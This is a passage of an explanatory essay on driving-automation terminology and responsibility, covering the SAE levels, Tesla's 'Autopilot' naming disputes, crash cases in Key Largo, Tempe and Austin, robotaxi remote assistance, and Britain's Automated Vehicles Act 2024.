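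The main argument for keeping J3016 is that people need a shared vocabulary and nobody has produced a clearly better one. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an SAE report for the standard's tenth anniversary, credits the common terms with helping engineers learn from each other's work. Kim and colleagues criticize the levels but agree that they help communication. They also cite Seppelt and colleagues, who looked for better names and found no optimal ones for Levels 2, 3 and 4.

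Kim and colleagues propose separating what the system can do, and where, from what the person must do. They suggest a detailed version for experts and a few plain driving modes for the public. The suggestion is sensible, but their evidence is thin and comes mainly from a three-hour workshop with seven experts in Europe. Even specialists misuse the current terms. Kim and colleagues describe "lane keeping assistance" as Level 1, although J3016 excludes it from the levels because it intervenes only briefly. They seem to mean lane centring, which steers continuously.

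### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Most drivers never have to deal with the SAE levels. Kim and colleagues checked the owners' manuals of six Level 2 systems and found the manufacturers' own product names instead of SAE levels. Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", two of the best-known names, both refer to Level 2 systems. The driver has to watch the road all the time, so "Level 2" would be a more accurate name.

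Tesla's marketing from 2021 claimed more than the product names did. It described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, filed accusations against Tesla's licences in November 2023. It argued that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared and still could not. Tesla later dropped the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" and began adding "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving".

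Administrative law judge Juliet Cox ruled against Tesla in 2025. Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) reports that the judge recommended suspending Tesla's licence to sell cars for 30 days, but regulators gave the company 90 days to make changes instead. Tesla argued in its defence that the DMV had known about the names of its driver-assistance features for years (Electrek, 2026).

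In December 2025 the California DMV found that Tesla had broken state law by using both terms misleadingly in its marketing. On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market cars in California and would keep its licences without a suspension.

Adding "Supervised" to the name is a real improvement, because buyers can now see from it that a person has to watch. But Smith (2025), in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, documents a broad consensus among developers, including Tesla, and regulators that "self-driving" correctly describes only a system whose user need not pay attention. By that definition, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" contradicts itself, and the buyer has to work out which part to believe. Other countries, including Britain, have gone further and restricted the term "self-driving"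 by law.

The DMV's finding is stronger evidence than an allegation, but it concerns Tesla's marketing. It does not establish what any particular driver believed.

### What drivers infer from a name

The clearest evidence that names affect beliefs comes from *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. It reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five Level 2 product names, chosen at random, so about 800 people were asked about each name. They did not mention the brands or explain what the systems did.

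IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48 per cent of those who heard the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought it would be safe to nap, compared with 3 per cent for the other names. "Autopilot" also had the highest share of people who thought each of the other activities in the survey was safe, including reading and texting.

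Respondents knew only the systems' names, so the differences are hard to explain by anything else. The survey measured first impressions, however, and an owner may learn better from the manual or the car's warnings. The names also led people to underestimate a system. Cadillac's Super Cruise was the only one of the five designed for hands-free driving, but at most a third of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with it.

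Researchers from the firm Westat tested whether such impressions last once people drive. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system received a short training. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed its capabilities and convenience, and the other half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both names referred to the same Super Cruise system in the same Cadillac with its badges covered, and neither set of materials contained anything false.

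Almost everyone in both groups understood that they still had to pay attention. But the AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe that the car could avoid vehicles to its sides, although all the materials said it could not. On a 31-mile motorway drive, this group spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. They were also more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly switched off, and a car at 60 mph travels about 134 metres in that time.

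The slow responses are more worrying than drivers taking their hands off the wheel, which Super Cruise allows. The name and the emphasis of the training changed together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the name alone. But it shows that people can know they must pay attention and still act as though the car needs less supervision.

Regular users show a similar pattern. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) surveyed about 600 owners, roughly 200 for each of three systems. It found that 53 per cent of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

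If names were the main cause, Autopilot would probably have come first. Super Cruise probably came first because its users can take their hands off the wheel and its television commercials show drivers clapping along to a song. The owners also differed in age and sex. The survey is good evidence that many regular users misunderstand Level 2, but it doesn't reliably show why.

Better names may help. In *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, Czupi and Shi (2025) showed 37 employees of a German federal research institute videos of dashboard displays for seven systems. One group saw plain names such as "Assisted Mode", usually followed by a short reminder of the person's role, while the other saw marketing-style names such as "Ultimate Pilot" and no reminders.

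The group given plain names and reminders answered 73 per cent of questions about their own role correctly, compared with 50 per cent for the other group. Six of its 19 members put all the system names in order of automation, while none of the 18 in the other group did. The first group also did better on which activities, such as napping, were allowed (53 against 44 per cent), but that difference could have been chance. More than half of the first group said they had relied on the reminders, so a sentence about what to do may matter more than the name.

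### The Benavides verdict and the federal investigations

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. According to WSHB, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, $200 million of this was punitive, and the verdict was the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

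Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the case was pending in summer 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Chamber and other business groups asked the court to throw out the verdict. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that punitive damages make no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026).

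McGee testified to trusting the technology too much and expecting the car to warn of an obstacle and brake. Tesla replied that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. If both are right, McGee had taken over part of the driving while relying on the car for the rest. The testimony is direct evidence that McGee misunderstood what the car would do. It is weaker evidence that the name "Autopilot" caused the misunderstanding, because McGee also had experience of the car, and the jury considered the design and Tesla's marketing as well as the name.

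The federal car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been more direct about the name, saying that "Autopilot" might lead drivers to think the system is more capable than it is. It said this in April 2024, when it closed an investigation that linked foreseeable misuse by drivers to at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. After closing the investigation, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

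NHTSA later opened investigations into Full Self-Driving, one in October 2024 over crashes in poor visibility and another in October 2025 over traffic violations such as running red lights. Electrek reports that NHTSA has since raised the visibility investigation to an "engineering analysis" of 3.2 million vehicles, one step short of a recall. Both investigations mainly concern whether the software can drive safely, which would matter whatever the product was called.

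### The supervisor in Tempe

A professional supervisor with an accurate job description can also fail to supervise. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the test operator, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. When the software recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for one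 second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Nobody can take over a car in the 0.2 seconds between the alarm and the crash, so only an operator who was already watching the road could have prevented it. Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down, where a phone was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

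The car's J3016 level would not have revealed any of this. Uber wanted software that could eventually drive without a person, so the feature was presumably Level 4 by design, and it would have stayed Level 4 with an operator on board. Yet that night the car's safety depended on continuous supervision, as at Level 2. SAE classifies features by their intended design for a reason, since calling the software Level 2 would have hidden what Uber was building. A bystander would have needed to know both the intended level and how much supervision the car required during the test.

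The Safety Board gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing too little to monitor its operators or prevent complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and had set Volvo's emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

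Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly take the blame for its failures, despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the system's reputation and the organisation behind it.

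The criminal case fits Elish's argument fairly well. Uber had chosen the software, the delay before braking and the crew size, but only the operator faced charges. The fit isn't perfect, since Vasquez had the means to stop the car and watched a show instead, but Elish's point still applies to how people divided the blame. Giving someone the job of supervisor makes it easy to treat every failure as a failure to supervise, even though people are known to supervise badly after hours in which nothing happens.

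The jury in the Benavides case put most of the responsibility on McGee, who should have been watching the road, and the rest on the company that designed and marketed the system.

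## Robotaxis: what remote workers do for cars with no driver

The cars that crashed in Key Largo and Tempe each had a person in the driver's seat who should have been watching the road. Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in that seat. Waymo, which had more than 3,000 cars in six American cities in February 2026, classifies its driving software as SAE Level 4, which means nobody has to take over when the software fails. But Waymo and its competitors also employ people in offices who respond to requests for information from their cars.

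J3016 names two jobs that such a person might do. *Remote assistance* means giving a driverless car information or advice so that it can continue its trip when its software can't handle a situation, while the software still steers and brakes. *Remote driving* means performing some or all of the driving task in real time from somewhere else, as the pilot of the pipeline vehicle does with a joystick.

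In one of J3016's examples of assistance, a car stops for a large object in its lane. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. The car moves because of the worker's instruction, even though the worker hasn't touched the controls.

### One request for help

Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, describes a typical request. A car reaches road works where cones narrow two lanes to one, but some cones are out of line or lying on their sides. The software can't tell with enough confidence which lane is open, so the car slows or stops and sends its camera and sensor data to a remote worker. The worker replies that the right lane is closed and the left lane is open. The software compares this reply with its own assessment of the left lane. The car drives on if the two agree; otherwise, it can send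 another request or stay where it is.

The details vary between companies. Seven described theirs in letters to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that if nobody responds to one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

Waymo says in its letter that its remote agents work as a pool and do not watch any particular car. A car's request goes to a free agent with the right training, who usually answers within seconds and then returns to the pool. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent replies. Some requests are trivial, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty, while others are for a path around an obstacle. In one example Waymo gives,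 the car waited to follow a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path.

Motional's cars stop and propose a plan, which the remote worker can approve or replace. This resembles level 5 on the 1978 scale, but the scale has no level for software that can still reject a plan after a person approves it, as Motional's can.

### The Senate hearing and the seven letters

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Senator Edward J. Markey that some of these workers were in the Philippines. Markey called this "completely unacceptable". He had written to the seven companies the day before the hearing, and his office published the results on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave to Markey's staff.

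| Company | Where the remote workers are | What they can do | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pennsylvania | Give information or advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Suggest driving choices or approve the car's own | 100 to 140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | United States | Give "limited, structured input" | 200 |
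| Tesla | Texas and California | Advise, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 for US staff, 250 for overseas staff |
| Zoox | United States | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 at worst |

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that reports allowing ordinary remote driving. Its workers may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and other options have failed, and they can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a remote worker prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. That is close to remote driving, although Waymo denies using remote drivers and says nobody has used the tool outside training.

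The companies' vocabulary makes the comparison harder. Motional says it has no "Remote Assistance Operators", only "Remote Vehicle Assistance". Zoox calls its workers "TeleGuidance tacticians". It writes that TeleGuidance "monitors" its cars but that the workers aren't "in the loop" until a car requests help. Nuro says its remote assistants "supervise" vehicles but doesn't explain whether they have to notice problems themselves, which would make their job supervision as well as assistance.

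Markey's office treats the differences in delay between companies as a sign that each is setting its own safety threshold. That seems right, but delay matters much more for remote driving than for assistance. At 10 mph a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver with that delay sees the view from 1.3 metres back. An agent who answers a question about a stopped car takes seconds to look and reply, so another tenth of a second makes little difference. The larger risk is that the scene changes during those seconds, which can happen wherever the agent sits. Markey's report cites research that found 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a similar limit for assistance.

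The complaint about driving licences is stronger. About 70 Waymo agents are on duty at any time. Roughly half are in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine licence but not an American one. Waymo trains them on the road rules where its cars operate and leaves collisions and other complicated events to a team in the United States. Still, when an agent's answer depends on American traffic law, it is reasonable to want proof that the agent knows it.

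### How often the cars ask for help

Markey also asked how often remote workers help and how often their input changes what the car does. All seven companies refused to say. Interiano wrote only that it varies. May Mobility argued that the companies' numbers weren't comparable and could mislead people, and Waymo called its figures trade secrets. Motional instead said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. That could mean that its cars send far fewer requests for help, or that the requests now concern other things.

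Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had disclosed similar figures in 2023. California suspended its driverless permits that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The New York Times then reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that cars opened sessions with remote workers that often, but resolved many of them before anybody looked. He said the sessions took up 2 to 4 per cent of driving time in total. Cruise told CNBC that a car asked for help every four to five miles and that it had about one remote worker for every 15 to 20 cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

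Cruise's cars seem barely able to drive when described as needing help every few miles, but nearly independent when described as driving without help at least 96 per cent of the time. At an average of 12 mph, a car takes about 22 minutes to cover 4.5 miles, so 27 to 54 seconds of help over that distance would take up 2 to 4 per cent of the time.

Waymo stresses how few agents it has, but that doesn't show that its cars rarely request help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles in that time. If they requested help as often as Cruise's cars did, once every 4.5 miles, agents would receive about 890,000 requests a week, or one per agent every 48 seconds. Agents who need only a few seconds for each answer could probably keep up, especially if the cars resolve most questions themselves first. Waymo says that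 its rate of requests per mile has fallen materially, and the rate may be far below Cruise's, but nobody outside the company can tell.

Markey's report argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, but that depends on what the help consists of. A single total would count a question about a dirty seat the same as one about a school bus, so Waymo has a point that the raw number isn't very informative. But this is a reason to publish more detail rather than nothing: requests by type, along with how often the answer changed the car's plan, which Markey had asked for.

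### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

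An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

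The companies had assured Markey that their software would not follow unsafe advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Waymo wrote, more cautiously, that its software can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths. Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances.

The software's ability to reject remote workers' advice protects against some kinds of bad advice better than others. It can check a suggested path against its own sensors, and it has a good chance of detecting a cyclist in the way. It is much harder for it to check an answer about something it could not identify with confidence. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous because a child might step out, and it is illegal even if no child does. The road ahead of the Waymo car may have been clear, so a check for obstacles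 could have found nothing wrong with driving on. Waymo's software may well be good at rejecting advice that would lead to a collision and still be poor at rejecting a false statement about a bus. One possible safeguard would be to require a second remote worker to agree before a car that has stopped for a bus sets off again.

Markey's office also asks whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, so neither Waymo's use of overseas staff nor the longer delay to the Philippines explains this error. The NTSB has not yet explained what the agent could see or why they answered "No".

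The remote worker's wrong answer may not be the whole explanation either, because the car in Austin might have moved off too early without it. Waymo had recalled its cars a month earlier because they sometimes stopped for a school bus and then set off before it had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had installed a software fix by then. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix on 9 November 2026, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents had happened after the fix was installed.

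NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet nevertheless reported that the NTSB had determined the cause, and that a "human safety operator failed to intervene". The worker did respond, but gave the wrong answer, whereas the magazine's wording suggests somebody watching the car, like the test operator in Tempe. The difference affects what Waymo should fix, because an agent who answers wrongly may need a better view or a clearer question, rather than the greater alertness a supervisor who fails to intervene may need.

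### Whether the remote worker is a driver

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that some remote assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", even though they can't steer. Driving includes recognising what is on the road, so a remote worker who tells a car the colour of a traffic light does part of the driving task. Koopman notes that this happened in an earlier Waymo mishap. Koopman suggests that a case "could (perhaps should)" be made that a Waymo car drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help, then returns to Level 4, as J3016 allows.

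Waymo says its software is always in charge of the driving task and treats a remote agent's answer as only one more input. Koopman replies that being in charge of a task isn't the same as performing all of it. The accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just one input to a computer, but the person pressing it is still driving.

The pedal comparison works only if the car nearly always follows the agent's suggestions, as it would speed up when a driver pressed the accelerator. Waymo's software can reject a suggestion, but Waymo hasn't published how often it does. "Adviser" would be a fair description of the agent if the software rejected half the suggestions, but Koopman would be closer to the truth if it rejected one in ten thousand.

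Koopman also challenged Waymo to state in writing that its remote assistants are not drivers. Waymo came close two weeks later, when it wrote in its letter to Markey, "We do not utilize remote drivers." It added that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote programme in 2025 and checked, among other things, that the work met the definition of remote assistance. That definition comes from guidance that an industry consortium wrote under Aurora's lead. The audit is decent evidence that Waymo's agents do what Waymo says they do, but it can't show whether the industry's definition correctly separates assistance from driving.

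Koopman is right that the agent in Novi did part of the driving. Of the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated, the software gathered the pictures, chose to move and carried out the move, while a person did a crucial piece of the analysis. But calling the car Level 2 would suggest more human supervision than there was. Nobody in Novi had the job of watching the road throughout, as a Level 2 driver does, and an agent who has answered one car goes back to the pool to help another. Koopman could reply that this is the problem, and that a company whose cars need a person's judgement should have to provide a proper driver. That is an argument about what the rules should require, not about which level the car was at.

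Miller thinks the dispute is overblown, because taxi drivers radio their dispatchers and truck drivers call their fleet managers without anyone concluding that they can't drive. In Miller's view, a car that can get remote help in an unclear situation is better than one that freezes or proceeds on a guess. Miller also doesn't see Peña's testimony as a confession, since Waymo had publicly described its remote staff in May 2024. But Miller criticises the industry for preferring not to draw attention to these workers.

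This argument is mostly persuasive, and there seems to be little reason to stop a car from requesting help when it can't interpret a scene. But the comparison with dispatchers is limited, because a taxi driver who hears over the radio that a school bus has its lights off can look at the bus and disagree, and will usually be right. The car in Austin requested help because it couldn't determine on its own whether the lights were on.

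### California's rules and the federal gap

Whether a remote worker counts as a driver has practical consequences in California, which adopted new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says some provisions took effect at once and others would follow over the next months. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the definitions and staffing requirements, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends the staffing requirements to commercial services.

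A remote driver needs an individual permit from the DMV and must have held a licence for three years. Being at fault in a crash that injured someone during that time disqualifies an applicant, as does a drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs only training, certification for each type of request, and a valid driver's licence. The section on assistants doesn't specify an American licence, so Waymo's Philippine staff may well satisfy it.

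California's definitions can be read to support Koopman's argument. The state defines a remote driver as someone who performs "part or all" of the driving task in real time, and defines that task to include recognising and classifying objects. Read literally, this definition could cover the agent who decided that the bus had no active signals. But the agent fits the definition of a remote assistant equally well, since an assistant provides "information or advice" when the car can't manage a situation. The DMV probably meant such answers to count as assistance, because the definition of a remote driver also mentions braking, steering, acceleration and shifting gear, and because the assistant category would otherwise cover little.

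California also requires remote assistants to be able to stop the car in its path and keep it there, which is more control than the word "assistant" suggests. May Mobility had told Markey that its remote workers were "incapable of overriding the vehicle", and a company with that design would have to add a stop function before using remote assistants in California. But assistants can have the power to stop a car without having a duty to watch it. In Austin, an agent could have stopped the car only after noticing that the answer was wrong.

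Companies must give the DMV their average and maximum delays, the conditions in which a car requests help, and the response times. Their required description of remote operations does not have to include how often cars request help. California's staffing rules cover the workers and their tools, whereas the MASS Code also requires a certificate for each remote centre that operates a ship.

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. The one exception is Zoox, whose NHTSA exemption expressly allows it to use remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

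### What "Level 4" told legislators

The Level 4 label on Waymo's cars correctly indicates that no passenger or remote worker has to take over the driving in an emergency. This fits the companies' accounts, which say the cars are supposed to pull over or stop by themselves if the connection fails. The cars do rely on remote workers, as Markey's report concludes from those stops, but mainly to finish the trip. A car that can always stop safely without help is as independent as Level 4 requires, even if it then blocks a lane until a remote worker responds.

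The level didn't show who might answer the car's requests for help, or from which country. It also couldn't distinguish Waymo's arrangement from Tesla's, because J3016 classifies what the software does while it is driving. The software may be Level 4 whether remote staff can only give the car advice or can drive it at 10 mph.

In a footnote to its account of the Austin case, the NTSB describes Level 4 as handling all aspects of driving "without human intervention". Another footnote on the same page defines remote assistance. The two are consistent if "intervention" means taking over the driving, but even a careful reader could easily conclude that no person had influenced what the car did.

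There is less evidence that the label misled the senators. Markey's report says that remote workers were largely unknown to the public, but it cites no survey. Miller's contrary evidence is that the information was available, which doesn't show that many people had read it. Markey's staff already knew something, because Aurora had briefed them on its remote assistance in October 2025. In 2026 they asked the companies directly and learned where the workers were, what licences they held, how long the delays were, and that Tesla's workers could drive. They still don't know how often a person's answer decides what a car does next.

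## British law: naming the responsible person instead of the level

Markey's staff had to write to seven companies to learn what people did for cars already labelled Level 4. British law reformers had the related problem of deciding who should answer for what such a car does. In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, proposed a new scheme for Great Britain. They explained the SAE levels to help readers follow the policy debate, but attached no legal duty to any of them. Parliament adopted the main parts of the scheme in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

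### Why the Law Commissions set the levels aside

The Law Commissions wanted an authority to check whether a car was good enough for the person inside to stop driving. An SAE level could not settle that, because it describes only what the manufacturer intends. The Commissions also found in their consultations that even people in the field disagreed about what each level covered. A common mistake was to think only a Level 5 car could finish a trip without human help.

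The line between Levels 3 and 4 was especially hard to use. It is supposed to depend on whether the car can reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, but this may only mean stopping in lane, which a Level 3 car can sometimes do too. Two cars that have both stopped in lane could therefore belong to different levels, and a court would have to use their design documents to tell which was which.

At Level 3, SAE also expects the user to notice an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre, without any alert and to pull over. The Law Commissions replied that even fully attentive drivers often handle blow-outs badly. German law expected users to respond to "obvious circumstances", and French law expected them to respond to emergency vehicles. The Law Commissions feared that lists of such events would be based on what the software couldn't handle, rather than on what somebody absorbed in an email could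 notice. The user might then be blamed for the software's failures, as in Elish's "moral crumple zone".

Their own test does not match any SAE level. It is stricter than Level 3 because the user has to respond only to a clear alert from the car, but looser than Level 4 because the case for the car's safety may rely partly on that response.

They also advised against using "autonomous" in legislation, partly because the word could lead people to underestimate how much empty cars rely on remote staff. Parliament used the word anyway, but defined it.

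### The test in section 1

Under section 1 of the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if equipment, not an individual, controls its motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". To pass the "self-driving test", a vehicle must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and must be able to do so "safely and legally" in particular places and circumstances. The transport secretary decides whether it passes.

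The definition of "autonomously" depends on what people are actually doing, regardless of their duties. In Tempe, Uber's software was driving while the test operator looked down at a phone. For those seconds the Volvo arguably met both conditions of the definition, but it would have failed the self-driving test because it could not safely travel autonomously.

"Equipment" includes software and electronics outside the vehicle that interact with it, so a car steered by a computer in a data centre could pass. For cars, this settles the question Friedman raised about ships steered by a computer ashore.

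Each authorisation must state what the self-driving feature is, how a person switches it on and off, where and when it may drive, and whether it needs a person in the car. If a car has several features, the authorisation must make it possible to tell which one was engaged at any moment. These details are similar to the list of modes that shipowners are asked to write under the MASS Code.

### Who answers for what

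| Role | Who has it | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | The company behind the vehicle, usually its manufacturer or software developer | Keeping the vehicle able to pass the test, and any traffic infraction it commits while driving itself |
| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle who could take control but is not controlling it | Taking over on demand, and a driver's other duties, such as insurance, tolls and parking, but not the driving itself |
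| No-user-in-charge operator | A licensed organisation | Detecting and responding to problems during a journey with no user-in-charge |

A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" when it does something that would be an offence, or would bring a penalty charge, if a person were in control. Under the Act, the transport secretary can then fine the company, order it to make changes or compensate other road users, or suspend the authorisation.

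The Law Commissions preferred these sanctions to prosecution because they wanted companies to report mistakes and learn from them. That only works if companies are honest, so hiding or falsifying safety information is a crime. The maximum sentence is five years, or 14 if somebody dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident the information would have warned about.

### Three cars under the Act

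The simplest case is a driver-assistance car, whose software steers and brakes on the motorway while the driver watches the road. Because the driver is monitoring with a view to immediate intervention, the car is not travelling autonomously, and the driver is responsible for how it drives. A driver who read a message instead of watching the road would still be responsible, because only the user of an authorised feature gets immunity.

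Suppose a car with an authorised motorway feature is approaching its exit at 70 mph while its user reads. It issues a "transition demand", which tells the user to take over within ten seconds, the minimum under the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping. The company is responsible if the car was speeding a minute earlier or drifts out of its lane six seconds into the countdown. After ten seconds, the user is responsible as a driver, even if they are still reading.

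The user has two protections. First, the car must deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and if it fails to, the user keeps their immunity for any offence that results. The Law Commissions expected the car at least to stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. Second, if the car has already made the situation dangerous when it hands over control, the user is not liable for the result as long as they then drive as a careful and competent driver would.

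The law divides responsibility clearly, but it is unclear how many seconds of warning a user needs before taking control. The Law Commissions found no agreed figure, and some of the people they consulted doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car without much more than ten seconds' warning. Parliament required only that the period be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, which, like "ample time" in the MASS Code, does not specify a number.

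An empty taxi has no user-in-charge, because that person must be inside the vehicle. The developer is responsible for the driving, and a licensed operator for dealing with problems. If someone in an office steers the taxi, or continuously watches its cameras, ready to brake, that person is controlling it and it isn't travelling autonomously. The Law Commissions first proposed counting a remotely watched car as self-driving, but changed their minds after a significant minority of respondents objected to treating a watcher outside the car differently from one inside.

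Remote assistance is harder to classify. Developers told the Law Commissions that their assistants would not monitor cars but would respond to alerts, much as a user-in-charge responds to a transition demand. In one example, an assistant looks through a car's cameras to check that it can safely mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass. Supporters said that such checks only supplement the software's monitoring and are not critical to safety. That is hard to accept in this example, because if the software has missed a child on the pavement, the assistant is the last person who could prevent the injury.

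An assistant who only answers a question is probably not monitoring "with a view to immediate intervention". But a careful assistant would keep watching, with a finger on the stop button, until the car was back on the road, and that looks much more like monitoring. The Act may therefore discourage careful watching, because the more closely staff watch a difficult manoeuvre, the weaker the claim that the car is driving itself.

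The Act is clearer about wrong answers like the one in Austin. Suppose an assistant tells a taxi that a police officer is waving it on, when the officer is signalling it to stop. The developer is responsible for the infraction unless it was "wholly caused" by the operator's breach of its licensing requirements. If a confusing question from the software also contributed, the developer is still responsible, even if the operator's staff were also at fault. The Law Commissions expected that one company would sometimes hold both roles and so be responsible either way.

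The detailed rules for these workers don't exist yet. In its call for evidence on the remaining regulations, the government asked how it should regulate remote assistance and remote driving, according to the law firm Shoosmiths in *The UK's roadmap for getting automated vehicles on the road*.

### Restricted words

The Act also creates two marketing offences. Under section 78, a business may not use certain terms to promote or supply a vehicle that the government has not authorised as self-driving. The *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026*, which ministers signed on 1 July 2026, contain the list:

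- automated
- automated driving
- autonomous
- autonomous driving
- drive autonomously
- drive itself
- driverless
- self-driving

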